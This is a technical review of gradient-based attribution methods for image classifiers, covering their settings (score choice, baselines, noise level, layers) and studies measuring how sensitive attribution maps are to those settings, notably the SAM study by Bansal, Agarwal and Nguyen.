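# Choosing and Tuning the Settings of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Neural Networks

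## What gradient-based attribution methods compute and which settings they have

Gradient-based attribution methods explain a single output of a neural network. For a given image and class, such a method produces an attribution map, an array of scores that measure how much each pixel or region counted for or against that class. The scores are computed from the network's gradients, which are the derivatives of an output with respect to the pixels or to some quantity inside the network. Most of the methods in use date from 2013 to 2017. Their uses range from debugging to medicine. For example, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, applied one to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, and found that the high scores fell on lesions a doctor would also point to.

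Nearly every method has settings (also known as hyperparameters) that the user must choose, such as a layer, a noise level or a reference image. The model and the image don't determine these settings, and changing one can change the map of the same prediction.

### The classifier

An image classifier takes in an image as an array of numbers, three per pixel for a colour image, and returns one number per class. The classifiers in this literature are mostly convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides small learned detectors, called filters (or channels), over its input. A filter's activation map is its response at every position. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) describes a layer's output as a block of size W × H × N, for width, height and number of filters. Most convolutional layers then apply a rectified linear unit (ReLU), the function max(x,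 0), which turns negative values into zero.

The last layer returns one raw score per class, $z_1, \dots, z_n$. These are the logits. A final function, the softmax, converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{i} e^{z_i}}$$

In the formulas below, $S_c$ is the score (logit or probability) of the class c that the user wants to explain.

### The methods

The **plain gradient** goes back to Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. In a linear classifier the weight on each pixel tells how much that pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to a particular image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives

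$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}.$$

A small change to a pixel with a large derivative moves the score a lot. Backpropagation computes all the derivatives in one backward pass through the network, applying the chain rule layer by layer.

**Gradient times input** multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value:

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, explain the difference between the gradient and its product with the input using a linear model of an investor's capital after ten years, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the sums put into two investments. The gradients are 1.05 and 10 whatever the sums are, so the gradient ranks the second investment higher. If the investor put 2,000 into the first and 100 into the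 second, the products are 2,100 and 1,000, which rank the first higher. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution because it describes the response to a tiny change, and the product a global one because it describes the effect of a feature compared with its absence.

**DeconvNet** and **guided backpropagation** change the backward pass itself, and only at the ReLUs. DeconvNet comes from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), by Zeiler and Fergus, who wanted to see which input patterns excite a given activation map. Guided backpropagation comes from Springenberg and colleagues. Let X be the number that entered a ReLU on the forward pass and R the signal that reaches it from above on the backward pass. The signal that goes on downwards is then

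- for the ordinary gradient, R if X > 0, otherwise 0;
- for DeconvNet, R if R > 0, otherwise 0;
- for guided backpropagation, R if both X > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0.

When X = −2 and R = 3, the gradient passes on 0, DeconvNet passes on 3, and guided backpropagation passes on 0. When X = 2 and R = −3, they pass on −3, 0 and 0, respectively. According to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), backpropagation takes its mask from the layer below, DeconvNet takes it from the layer above, and guided backpropagation uses both. Guided backpropagation gives a sharper result than the gradient, but that result is not the derivative of the class score.

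**Grad-CAM** is the best known of the CAM (class activation mapping) methods, which add up the activation maps of one layer with class-specific weights. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take as the weight of filter k the average derivative of the score over the Z positions of its activation map $A^k$:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

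The ReLU keeps only the regions that count in favour of the class. The map has the resolution of the layer, which is 14 × 14 for the last convolutional layer of the VGG network that Selvaraju and colleagues used, and interpolation then enlarges it to the image's size. The map shows a region rather than individual pixels, but it separates classes well. On a picture with a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues found that the guided backpropagation maps for the two animals were nearly identical, while the Grad-CAM map for each covered the right animal.

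**SmoothGrad** averages the gradients at n noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}(x + g_j), \qquad g_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here each $g_j$ is random noise with standard deviation σ. Plain gradient maps look speckled, and Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) conjecture in *SmoothGrad* that this is because the derivatives fluctuate sharply over small changes to the image. When they moved an image along a path so short that its two ends looked the same to a person, the derivatives for a single pixel varied widely. A local average should therefore be more meaningful than the value at one point. They allow that the smoothing may work for other reasons. The same averaging can be applied to any other gradient-based method.

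**Integrated Gradients (IG)** averages gradients too, but along a path. The path starts from a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for absent information, and runs in a straight line to the real input:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores of all pixels add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice a sum over m points on the line replaces the integral.

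**Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)** sets out from the class score itself and hands it back through the network layer by layer, under the name of relevance. In the most common version, the ε rule, each unit j divides its relevance $r_j$ among the units i below it in proportion to what each contributed:

$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}x_i}{a_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(a_j)}\, r_j, \qquad a_j = \sum_{i'} w_{ji'}x_{i'} + b_j$$

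Here $w_{ji}$ is the weight from i to j, $b_j$ is a constant (the bias), and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Ancona and colleagues proved that in a network whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs, this rule gives the same result as gradient times input. LRP is a family of methods, and its other rules do not give that result.

### Why the plain gradient can mislead

Sundararajan and colleagues use a network with one input and one ReLU, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which equals min(x, 1). The output rises with the input until x = 1, then stays constant. At x = 2 the output is 1, and all of it is due to the input, since f(0) = 0. But the gradient at x = 2 is 0, and so is gradient times input.

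IG with a baseline of 0 gives the expected answer. The slope is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half, so the average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1.

Sundararajan and colleagues count LRP among the methods that get past flat regions by taking large steps instead of infinitesimal ones. But by the proof of Ancona and colleagues, LRP's ε rule must give the same result as gradient times input in this network. A hand calculation confirms this. The ReLU is off at x = 2, so all the relevance goes to the constant 1 and the input gets 0.

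The zero gradient is correct, because a small change at x = 2 would not change the output. But a reader would be wrong to take it as the share of the output that x produced. Such flat regions are common in trained classifiers, and *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on gradient-based attribution, lists handling them among the requirements for any attribution method.

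### Which score to differentiate

Every method above needs a score to start from, and the usual candidates are the logit $z_c$ and the probability $p_c$. They can give different maps because the probability depends on all the logits. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives $\log p_c = z_c - \log\sum_i e^{z_i}$. Differentiating this with respect to a pixel x and multiplying by $p_c$ gives

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x} = p_c\Big(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x} - \sum_i p_i\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x}\Big) = p_c\sum_{k\neq c} p_k\Big(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x}\Big),$$

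where the last step uses the fact that the probabilities add up to 1. A pixel therefore scores well if it raises the logit of class c by more than it raises those of the competing classes. Suppose a network gives "cat" 0.8 and "dog" 0.2, and a certain pixel has no effect on the cat logit but lowers the dog logit with a derivative of −1. The gradient of the cat logit is 0 at that pixel. The gradient of the cat probability is 0.8 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.16, so the pixel now counts as evidence for a cat.

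*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the same identity for whole Grad-CAM maps before their final ReLU. The map for the probability is a weighted sum of the differences between the target class's map and each other class's map, so regions that raise the scores of several classes together largely cancel out.

Whether this is a merit depends on the question. Simonyan and colleagues preferred the logit when generating synthetic images that maximise a class, because a probability can be raised by suppressing the other classes, and the images they got from probabilities were poor. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, give an argument against the logit. Adding the same quantity t to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, even if t depends on the image, but it changes the gradient of each logit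 by the gradient of t. So two networks that always give the same probabilities can have quite different logit maps. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this with a network altered so that t depended heavily on one corner of the last pooling layer. The Grad-CAM maps from logits were badly distorted, while those from probabilities stayed the same. This was a deliberate manipulation, so it does not show how far ordinary training produces such differences.

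The gradient of the probability, however, almost vanishes when the network is nearly certain, because all the $p_k$ in the formula are then close to zero. For this reason, Lerma and Lucas suggest logits for Grad-CAM and probabilities for methods that average along a path, such as IG.

A third candidate is the log-probability. Its gradient at a given image is the gradient of the probability divided by $p_c$, which is the same number for every pixel, so a plain gradient or Grad-CAM map changes only in scale. In SmoothGrad and IG, $p_c$ differs from one noisy copy or path point to the next, so the map can change in shape. This fits an example from Lerma and Lucas, in which the switch didn't visibly change the Grad-CAM map but did visibly change the map from a variant that averages along a path.

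The most direct measurements contradict Lerma and Lucas's advice. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) trained networks to switch to a chosen class whenever an image contained a planted pattern, so they knew which pixels a good map should pick out. They then restored the highest-scoring pixels to their clean values and checked whether the network still switched. On three image datasets, CAM methods tended to do better with probabilities, while IG and its relatives tended to do better with logits. Neither score was consistently better for the plain gradient or SmoothGrad. The gap between the two scores narrowed as the number of classes grew. A planted pattern is unusually simple evidence, so these results may not carry over to natural objects, but Lerma and Lucas offer only derivations and a few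 example images. The matter is still open, and it seems best to choose the score that fits the question being asked (what raised this class, or what raised it above the others) and to state the choice.

Two software packages can both offer Integrated Gradients (IG) but differentiate different outputs of the model, and the user may not notice. Sundararajan and colleagues define IG for a function with values between 0 and 1 and print softmax scores beside their maps. *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (Alber, 2019) removes the softmax from the model before running any method, including IG.

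### Signs, colours and clipping

A pixel-level method outputs one signed number per pixel and colour channel. Turning these numbers into a picture requires several more decisions.

The first setting is whether to keep the sign of the scores. Simonyan and colleagues took absolute values. Ancona and colleagues object that this hides the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against it. Smilkov and colleagues found that the better choice depends on the data. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that are always white on black, a positive gradient indicates evidence for the class. In ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, absolute values gave clearer pictures, possibly because the sign there depends on context. A ball would have a negative gradient if it were dark on a bright background and a positive one if it were bright on a dark background. On the benchmark of Yang and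 colleagues, absolute values helped the plain gradient, guided Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad on all three datasets and made little difference to Grad-CAM. For IG, the benefit varied with the brightness of the images, and Yang and colleagues kept the signs because completeness holds only for signed scores.

Pooling over colour channels is a similar choice. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value among the three channels, while IG users commonly add the channels up. Unlike the largest absolute value, the sum preserves completeness. A pixel with scores of +3 for red, 0 for green and −3 for blue gets 3 by the first rule and 0 by the second.

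A few pixels usually have far higher gradients than the rest, so a map whose colour scale runs up to the highest value can come out almost black. To avoid this, Smilkov and colleagues clip the values at the 99th percentile, which gives the top 500 or so pixels in a 224 × 224 image the same brightness. Clipping doesn't harm the overall impression, but a clipped map can't be used to rank the most important pixels.

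Multiplying by the input also tends to make maps crisper, though Smilkov and colleagues warn that the crispness may come from edges in the photograph and not from the network. It gives a score of 0 to any pixel whose value is 0. If 0 encodes black, a black ball on a white background scores 0 however much the network depended on it. Many networks receive images with the average colour subtracted, so pixels of the average colour score 0 instead. IG likewise gives a score of 0 to pixels that match its baseline.

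### Numerical and defining settings

*Numerical settings* control only how accurately a method computes a fixed quantity. The number of steps in IG is one example. For min(x, 1) at x = 2 with a baseline of 0, the exact answer is 1, and the sum that Sundararajan and colleagues give for the integral comes to 0.8 with 5 steps, 0.96 with 25 and 0.99 with 101. A user can raise the number of steps until the answer stops changing. Completeness provides another check, because it requires the scores to add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline.

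Other settings change the quantity being computed. If the baseline in the same example is 0.5 instead of 0, IG converges to 0.5, and with a baseline of 1 it converges to 0. All three answers are exact and pass the completeness check. Similarly, SmoothGrad's average slope at x = 2 is the probability that a noisy copy lands below 1, which depends on the noise level σ. It is about 0.02 for σ = 0.5, 0.16 for σ = 1 and 0.31 for σ = 2. More samples bring the estimate closer to the value for the chosen σ, but they don't help the user choose σ. The baseline and σ are *defining settings*, which have no stopping point of this kind. The division into numerical and defining settings is this reference's own, not standard vocabulary.

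| Method | Setting | Usual value | Source | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Layer | Last convolutional layer | Selvaraju and colleagues | Defining |
| Grad-CAM | Filters | All in the layer, weighted by their average gradient | Selvaraju and colleagues | Defining |
| SmoothGrad | Noise level | σ of 10–20% of the range of pixel values | Smilkov and colleagues | Defining |
| SmoothGrad | Samples | About 50 | Smilkov and colleagues | Numerical |
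| IG | Baseline | Black image | Sundararajan and colleagues | Defining |
| IG | Path | Straight line | Sundararajan and colleagues | Defining |
| IG | Steps | 20–300 | Sundararajan and colleagues | Numerical |
| LRP | Propagation rule | ε rule in fully connected layers, another (alpha-beta) in convolutional ones | Alber | Defining |

The plain gradient, gradient times input, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation have no row because their only settings are the shared choices. Among the shared choices, the score, the sign and the pooling of colours are defining settings. Clipping for display changes the picture but not the underlying attribution scores.

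The defaults in the table are not equally well supported. The range for IG steps comes from a numerical criterion, an error within 5%, but it doesn't suit every network. Sundararajan and colleagues needed 100 to 1,000 steps for a highly nonlinear translation network. The SmoothGrad values come from looking at maps. Smilkov and colleagues judged that 10–20% noise balanced sharpness against structure, though the best level varied from image to image, and they saw little change beyond 50 samples. Selvaraju and colleagues gave a reason in advance for using the last convolutional layer. They argued that deeper layers respond to more meaningful things, such as parts of objects, and that the last convolutional layer is the deepest one that still retains spatial information.

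The ε in LRP is a numerical setting when it is tiny and only prevents division by zero. It becomes a defining setting when it is large, because it then absorbs weak and contradictory contributions and leaves a sparser map, as Nielsen and colleagues note.

Both kinds differ from the hyperparameters of training, such as the learning rate or the amount of regularisation. Training hyperparameters affect the network itself, and a developer can compare their values by the network's accuracy on held-out images. Springenberg and colleagues tried four learning rates for each of their networks and reported the best. Attribution settings are applied after training and don't change the network's predictions, so accuracy cannot rank them. The two are easy to confuse because training also affects how maps look. Smilkov and colleagues got cleaner maps by adding noise during training, but those maps explain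 a different network. In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) compared ordinary networks with networks trained to resist deliberately misleading images. They used the same attribution settings for both, applying SmoothGrad to the log-probability with 100 samples and 10% noise, so the sparser, more outline-like maps of the resistant networks could not come from a change of settings.

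## Measuring how much a setting changes the explanation

Most default values of attribution settings come from looking at example maps, and researchers still often choose values this way. For example, *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), a study of training methods that also steer a network's explanations, uses 64 noisy copies for SmoothGrad and 64 steps for IG, both chosen by inspecting representative examples. Researchers rarely check such choices. Of the 75 studies covered in *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2024), a review of explanation methods for brain scans, 62 did not evaluate robustness of any kind.

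A sensitivity test measures how much an attribution map changes when one setting is changed and everything else stays fixed. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) ran what they describe as the first systematic study of this kind.

### Varying one setting at a time

The procedure is as follows:

1. Fix the trained network, the image and the class.
2. Pick one setting, a reference value $h_0$ for it (often the published default) and some other values $h_1, \dots, h_m$. Leave the remaining settings alone.
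3. Compute a map $A(h)$ for each value, bring the maps to a common scale, and average the similarity between the reference map and the others:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \mathrm{sim}\big(A(h_0), A(h_k)\big)$$

4. Give every map a quality score and take the standard deviation of the scores.

The user then repeats these steps for many images. The quality scores matter because two maps can differ in thousands of pixels and still be equally good. Bansal and colleagues used localization error (how badly a map misses the labelled object), deletion (how fast the class probability falls as the highest-scoring pixels disappear) and insertion (how fast it rises as they are put back). These scores also have settings, such as the value that replaces a deleted pixel. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024), which worked with images of grain, warns that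 many of these settings drastically change the result. They therefore need to stay fixed during the test as well.

The measured sensitivity to a setting depends on the range of values tested. Varying the number of optimisation steps from 10 to 450 will usually change the explanation more than varying it from 290 to 310, and there is no common unit for comparing optimisation steps with, say, pixels of blur. A ranking of settings by sensitivity therefore holds only for the ranges tested.

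Varying one setting at a time also can't reveal how settings interact. In SmoothGrad, the number of samples has no effect when σ = 0, because every noisy copy is the original image, but it can have a large effect at a higher σ. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) reports similar interactions in methods that trace a prediction back to training examples instead of pixels. The value of one setting changed how much another affected the quality score, and the best values differed between datasets and models. A user who suspects an interaction can vary two settings together on a small grid.

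### Similarity measures

Bansal and colleagues took their three similarity measures from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues.

**Spearman rank correlation** compares the order of the pixels. Rank the K pixels of each map by score, and let $d_i$ be the difference between the two ranks of pixel i. Then, if there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{K(K^2-1)}$$

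A rank correlation of 1 means that two maps put the pixels in the same order, and −1 means the reverse order. The size of the scores doesn't matter. If four pixels score 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in one map and 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in another, the rank correlation is 1, although the top pixel's share of the total has dropped from 60% to 40%. Every pixel also counts equally, so in a 224 × 224 map, which has 50,176 pixels, changes in the order of background pixels with scores near zero can lower the correlation even if the bright region stays in the same place. A user who cares only about the bright region can count how many pixels are in the top k of both maps. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) lists this measure as top-k intersection.

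Rank correlation also depends on whether the user keeps the signs of the attributions. Taking absolute values moves a pixel at −0.9 from the bottom of the ranking to the top, and Adebayo and colleagues report the correlation both ways. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, cite a case in which IG failed a test with absolute values and passed it with signed ones. The test requires maps to change when the network's weights are randomised.

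**Structural similarity (SSIM)** was designed to judge image quality. It compares two maps A and B inside a small window around each pixel, then averages over all windows:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_A\mu_B + C_1)(2\sigma_{AB} + C_2)}{(\mu_A^2+\mu_B^2+C_1)(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2)}$$

Here μ is the mean in the window, σ² is the variance and $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance. According to *Understanding SSIM* (2020), the original version uses 11 × 11 windows, with $C_1 = (0.01L)^2$ and $C_2 = (0.03L)^2$, where L is the width of the range of values. Two identical maps have an SSIM of 1.

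*Understanding SSIM* shows that the formula exaggerates differences near zero. With pixel values from 0 to 1, comparing a flat patch at 0.5 with one at 0.6 gives a score of 0.98, while comparing a patch at 0 with one at 0.1 gives 0.01. This is a problem for attribution maps because their backgrounds are mostly close to zero.

Noise also lowers SSIM. Binder and colleagues prove that, among maps with given window means and no negative covariance, the expected SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero, which is what unrelated noise produces. A low SSIM may therefore reflect noise rather than a change in the explanation. How low SSIM gets depends on the scale of the maps. For two unrelated noise maps with a mean of zero on a scale from −1 to 1 (L = 2 and $C_2$ = 0.0036), the formula gives an SSIM of about 0.04 if their standard deviation is 0.2 and about 0.82 if it is 0.02. Bansal and colleagues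 scaled most of their maps by dividing by the largest absolute value. With that scaling, a single extreme pixel shrinks all the other scores and can give unrelated maps a high SSIM.

**Correlation of gradient histograms** compares the outlines and texture of two maps. The gradients here are changes of brightness across the map, not derivatives of the network. For each small cell of a map, a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) records how strongly the brightness changes in each direction. The measure is the Pearson correlation between the two maps' histograms. Because it uses only edges, two maps can correlate highly even when they mark different regions as important. LIME, for example, divides the image into superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels) and gives each patch one score. The *SAM* supplement reports high HOG correlations for LIME even where the other measures were low,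 and suggests that the shared superpixel outlines are the reason.

None of the three measures uses the distance between positions, so a bright spot that moves by 20 pixels can change the score as much as one that moves by 100. If a checkerboard of single pixels shifts by one pixel, its rank correlation with the original is −1, although a viewer would hardly see a difference. Earth mover's distance, the least work needed to rearrange one map into the other, does depend on distance. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) compared metrics for models that predict where people look. Earth mover's distance was the only one that took distance into account, but it ranked the models much as several simpler metrics did.

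### The study by Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen

Bansal and colleagues studied seven methods. Four use gradients directly: the plain gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and IG. The other three are perturbation methods, which change the image and observe the output. Sliding Patch covers one square of the image at a time and records the change in the class probability. LIME greys out random sets of superpixels and works out each superpixel's contribution from the resulting probabilities. Meaningful-Perturbation searches for the smallest area that, when blurred, brings the class probability close to zero.

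They explained the predictions of four classifiers: the convolutional networks GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and an adversarially robust version of each. The robust versions were trained on images with small changes designed to mislead them, so that such changes would no longer alter their answers. The test images were 1,735 ImageNet photographs that all four networks classified correctly.

The table gives the values and the resulting SSIM. Each pair of numbers shows the mean for the ordinary network, then for the robust one. The last column is the SSIM of the least consistent image on the ordinary ResNet-50. Where there is a dash, Bansal and colleagues give the means only in a chart.

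| Method and setting | Reference | Compared with | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | Worst image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, samples | 50 | 100, 200, 500, 800 | 0.64 / 0.96 | 0.79 / 0.98 | 0.36 |
| SmoothGrad, noise level σ | 0.2 | 0.1, 0.3 | – | – | 0.14 |
| Sliding Patch, side in pixels | 29 | 5, 17, 41, 53 | 0.62 / 0.65 | 0.82 / 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Sliding Patch, side in pixels | 53 | 52, 54 | 0.92 / 0.99 | 0.96 / 0.99 | 0.77 |
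| LIME, random seed | 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.59 / 0.71 | 0.56 / 0.67 | 0.18 |
| LIME, samples | 500 | 1,000 | – | – | 0.09 |
| Meaningful-Perturbation, random seed | 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.74 / 0.96 | 0.72 / 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Meaningful-Perturbation, blur radius | 10 | 5, 30 | – | – | 0.09 |
| Meaningful-Perturbation, iterations | 300 | 10, 150, 450 | – | – | 0.27 |

The images whose explanations change most matter to anyone who explains single predictions. For at least one photograph, changing the random seed produced a Meaningful-Perturbation map that had almost nothing in common with the original.

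SmoothGrad's pixel scores changed as the number of samples grew, even though the maps looked stable to the eye. On the ResNet-50 image with an SSIM of 0.36, the summed difference between the maps from 50 and 800 samples was more than five times as large as for the robust network. Changing the noise level, σ, visibly changed the maps. In the supplement's example, a higher σ made the ordinary network's map noisier and the robust network's map smoother.

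There is less evidence on IG. The supplement keeps the number of steps at 100 and varies only the number of trials, which are repetitions of the whole integration whose results are averaged. It compares the IG maps of an ordinary network with the gradient-times-input maps of its robust version. On one example image, the SSIM with the robust network's map was 0.79 for the ordinary network's gradient-times-input map, 0.86 for its IG map with 10 trials and 0.88 with 100. So switching to IG raised the similarity more than increasing the number of trials did. The experiment doesn't compare different kinds of baseline, such as black and blurred images.

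The quality scores also varied. For localization, the standard deviation within an image averaged 51% of the mean score for the ordinary networks and 31% for the robust ones. These figures pool SmoothGrad's sample count, both patch-size sweeps and the two random seeds. For SmoothGrad alone, the percentages calculated from the supplement are 50% for GoogLeNet and 43% for ResNet-50, compared with 19% and 24% for their robust versions. SmoothGrad's insertion and deletion scores varied by about 20% of their mean on the ordinary networks and by 3–4% on the robust ones.

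A small change in the map can change a score a lot. Making the sliding patch one pixel larger or smaller left the SSIM above 0.9, but the localization error had a standard deviation of 0.09 for GoogLeNet and 0.12 for ResNet-50, about a quarter of the mean error.

### Why dataset averages hide sensitivity

Papers usually report one quality score per method, averaged over all test images. Suppose two images score 0.2 and 0.8 under one setting, and 0.8 and 0.2 under another. The mean is 0.5 both times, so the setting appears to make no difference, although each image's score changed by 0.6. To detect such changes, Bansal and colleagues computed the standard deviation across settings for each image, then averaged these deviations over images.

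They also reversed the order of the calculation, averaging over images first, to find out which settings matter most. By this measure, the number of superpixels in LIME changed the insertion score 130.5 times as much as the random seed did. In Meaningful-Perturbation, the number of iterations had 74 times the effect of the seed, and the blur radius had 16.6 times the effect.

These ratios are a poor guide to how much a single explanation varies. A new seed raises the scores of some images and lowers those of others, and these changes largely cancel in the mean. If the changes are independent, averaging over 1,735 images shrinks their standard deviation by a factor of √1,735, or about 42. LIME's insertion score on ResNet-50 had a standard deviation of 0.042 within an image, which would become 0.001 in the dataset mean. Changing the number of superpixels tends to move many images' scores in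 the same direction, so averaging does not remove the effect. A developer choosing a default for a whole dataset can use the average, but someone who has to defend the explanation of one scan needs the spread within an image.

### The effect of robust training

Across the tested settings and the three quality scores, explanations of the robust networks were on average 2.4 times less variable. Based on the supplement's numbers, this ratio was about 3.8 for SmoothGrad's sample count, 2.7 for Meaningful-Perturbation's seed, 1.5 for large changes of patch size and less than 1.2 for LIME's seed. However, the SSIM for large changes of patch size was lower on the robust ResNet-50 (0.69) than on the ordinary one (0.82). Bansal and colleagues suggest that robust training protects against changes to individual pixels, whereas LIME (like Sliding Patch) alters whole patches.

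The gain for SmoothGrad follows from the way it averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. When Bansal and colleagues added noise to an image, the rank correlation between the gradient maps before and after was about 36 times as high for the robust networks. If the gradient is nearly the same at every noisy copy, the average depends little on the number of copies or the noise level σ. A network that was exactly linear around the image would give the same SmoothGrad map for every sample count and every σ.

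Robust training made the networks less accurate. GoogLeNet classified 68.86% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, while its robust version classified 50.94% correctly. For ResNet-50, accuracy fell from 75.59% to 56.25%. Robust training also produces a different network, so it can't make the explanations of an existing network more stable.

Bansal and colleagues also conclude from the comparison that methods which remove noise can make two different networks look alike. As they increased the number of samples, the SmoothGrad map of the ordinary ResNet-50 became more similar to the plain gradient map of the robust one, with SSIM rising by a factor of up to 1.4 on average. Guided backpropagation had a similar effect, with a mean SSIM of 0.377 against 0.239 for the two plain gradients. Their conclusion may be right, but the result of Binder and colleagues suggests a less worrying explanation.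 Noise lowers the SSIM between any two maps, so removing it would raise the similarity wherever two networks rely on some of the same evidence.

### How far the results reach

The largest effects came from perturbation methods. LIME had the lowest mean SSIM on both ordinary networks, and the comparison of settings by their effect on dataset means included only Sliding Patch, LIME and Meaningful-Perturbation. Bansal and colleagues discuss Meaningful-Perturbation under the heading of gradient-based maps, presumably because it uses gradients to find its mask, but its instability comes from that search. On the ordinary ResNet-50 the search kept fluctuating, while on the robust version it settled within about 10 iterations. The sweep included 10 iterations as one of its values, so some of the measured sensitivity comes from stopping the search soon after it started.

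Part of SmoothGrad's variation is sampling error. Maps from 50 and 800 samples estimate the same average gradient, but the 50-sample map is noisier. Bansal and colleagues used the 50-sample map as the reference, so its noise affected every comparison. Suppose that noise and the true average contribute equally to the variation among pixels in a 50-sample map. Its expected correlation with an independent 800-sample map is then about 0.69. Two independent 50-sample maps would correlate at only 0.5, so rerunning SmoothGrad with 50 samples would change the map more than raising the count to 800.

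Separating a setting's effect from random variation takes repeated runs at the same value. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) computed ten SmoothGrad explanations of each input for every sample count and measured the distance between all pairs. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) repeatedly ran a method that hides random parts of an image, and found that maps from different seeds became more similar as the number of masks increased. IG with a fixed baseline has no randomness, so its maps can be compared directly from one step count to the next.

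The study also leaves out most of the defining settings of gradient-based methods. It covers SmoothGrad's noise level, but not Grad-CAM's layer or filters, the choice of baseline for IG, or LRP's rules. Its figures for how much SmoothGrad's quality scores vary come from changing only the sample count.

### Later studies

Few researchers have followed up. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists six works that measure sensitivity to settings, the latest from 2021. In one of them, Graziani and colleagues used the measurement to choose a setting's value, adjusting it step by step until the explanations stopped changing.

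*MUPAX* (2025) varied the settings of several existing methods while testing a new one, so the comparison was not independent. It measured an explanation's quality by a classifier's macro F1 (an accuracy measure that weights all classes equally) on the part of the image the explanation retained. It describes LIME's results as robust because increasing the number of features from 5 to 15 raised the score only slightly, to 0.92. But the explanation lost its focus, since with 15 features it covered most of the image, including the background.

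Some other changes in *MUPAX* had a large effect. Using an average image as the baseline instead of zero lowered the score to 0.56, and taking the maximum of the gradients instead of their mean lowered it to 0.33. Two further variants, a single black image and a set of 10 background images, also scored 0.33. With two equally common classes, a classifier that always gives the same answer scores 0.33, so equal scores at that level can't show that the maps agree.

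*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) measured how much attribution maps changed when the image, rather than a setting, changed slightly. It compared methods on a convolutional network and several vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate them through attention. Higher scores mean less stable maps. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that weights filters differently, scored 0.19 on the convolutional network and 17.18 on the transformer ViT-B/16, but on Swin-B, another transformer, it was as stable as Grad-CAM. VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their mean, scored 73.5 on Swin-B. A handful of images dominated these averages, and each average came from a single random seed. The results suggest that stability measured on one architecture may not hold on another. There seems to be no direct repeat of the Bansal study on transformers, though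 one may have been missed.

### Whether insensitivity is a virtue

Subhash and colleagues say that explanations should ideally be insensitive to the settings that generate them. This is right for numerical settings, where any remaining change is error. It's harder to defend for defining settings, because these change what the scores measure. For example, IG's scores for min(x, 1) differ between baselines and are all correct, so a method that gave the same score for every baseline would be wrong for some of them.

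A method can also be perfectly insensitive to its settings without explaining anything. If it returned the same grey square for every image, network and setting, it would have a similarity of 1 in any sweep. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), by Yeh and colleagues, makes the same point about sensitivity to small changes in the image, and adds that some sensitivity is natural when the network itself responds sharply. *Does Explainability Transfer?* reports that attention rollout, which traces attention weights through the layers of a transformer, was highly stable on ViT-B/16, with a score of 0.09, but its maps were nearly flat and pointed to no particular region.

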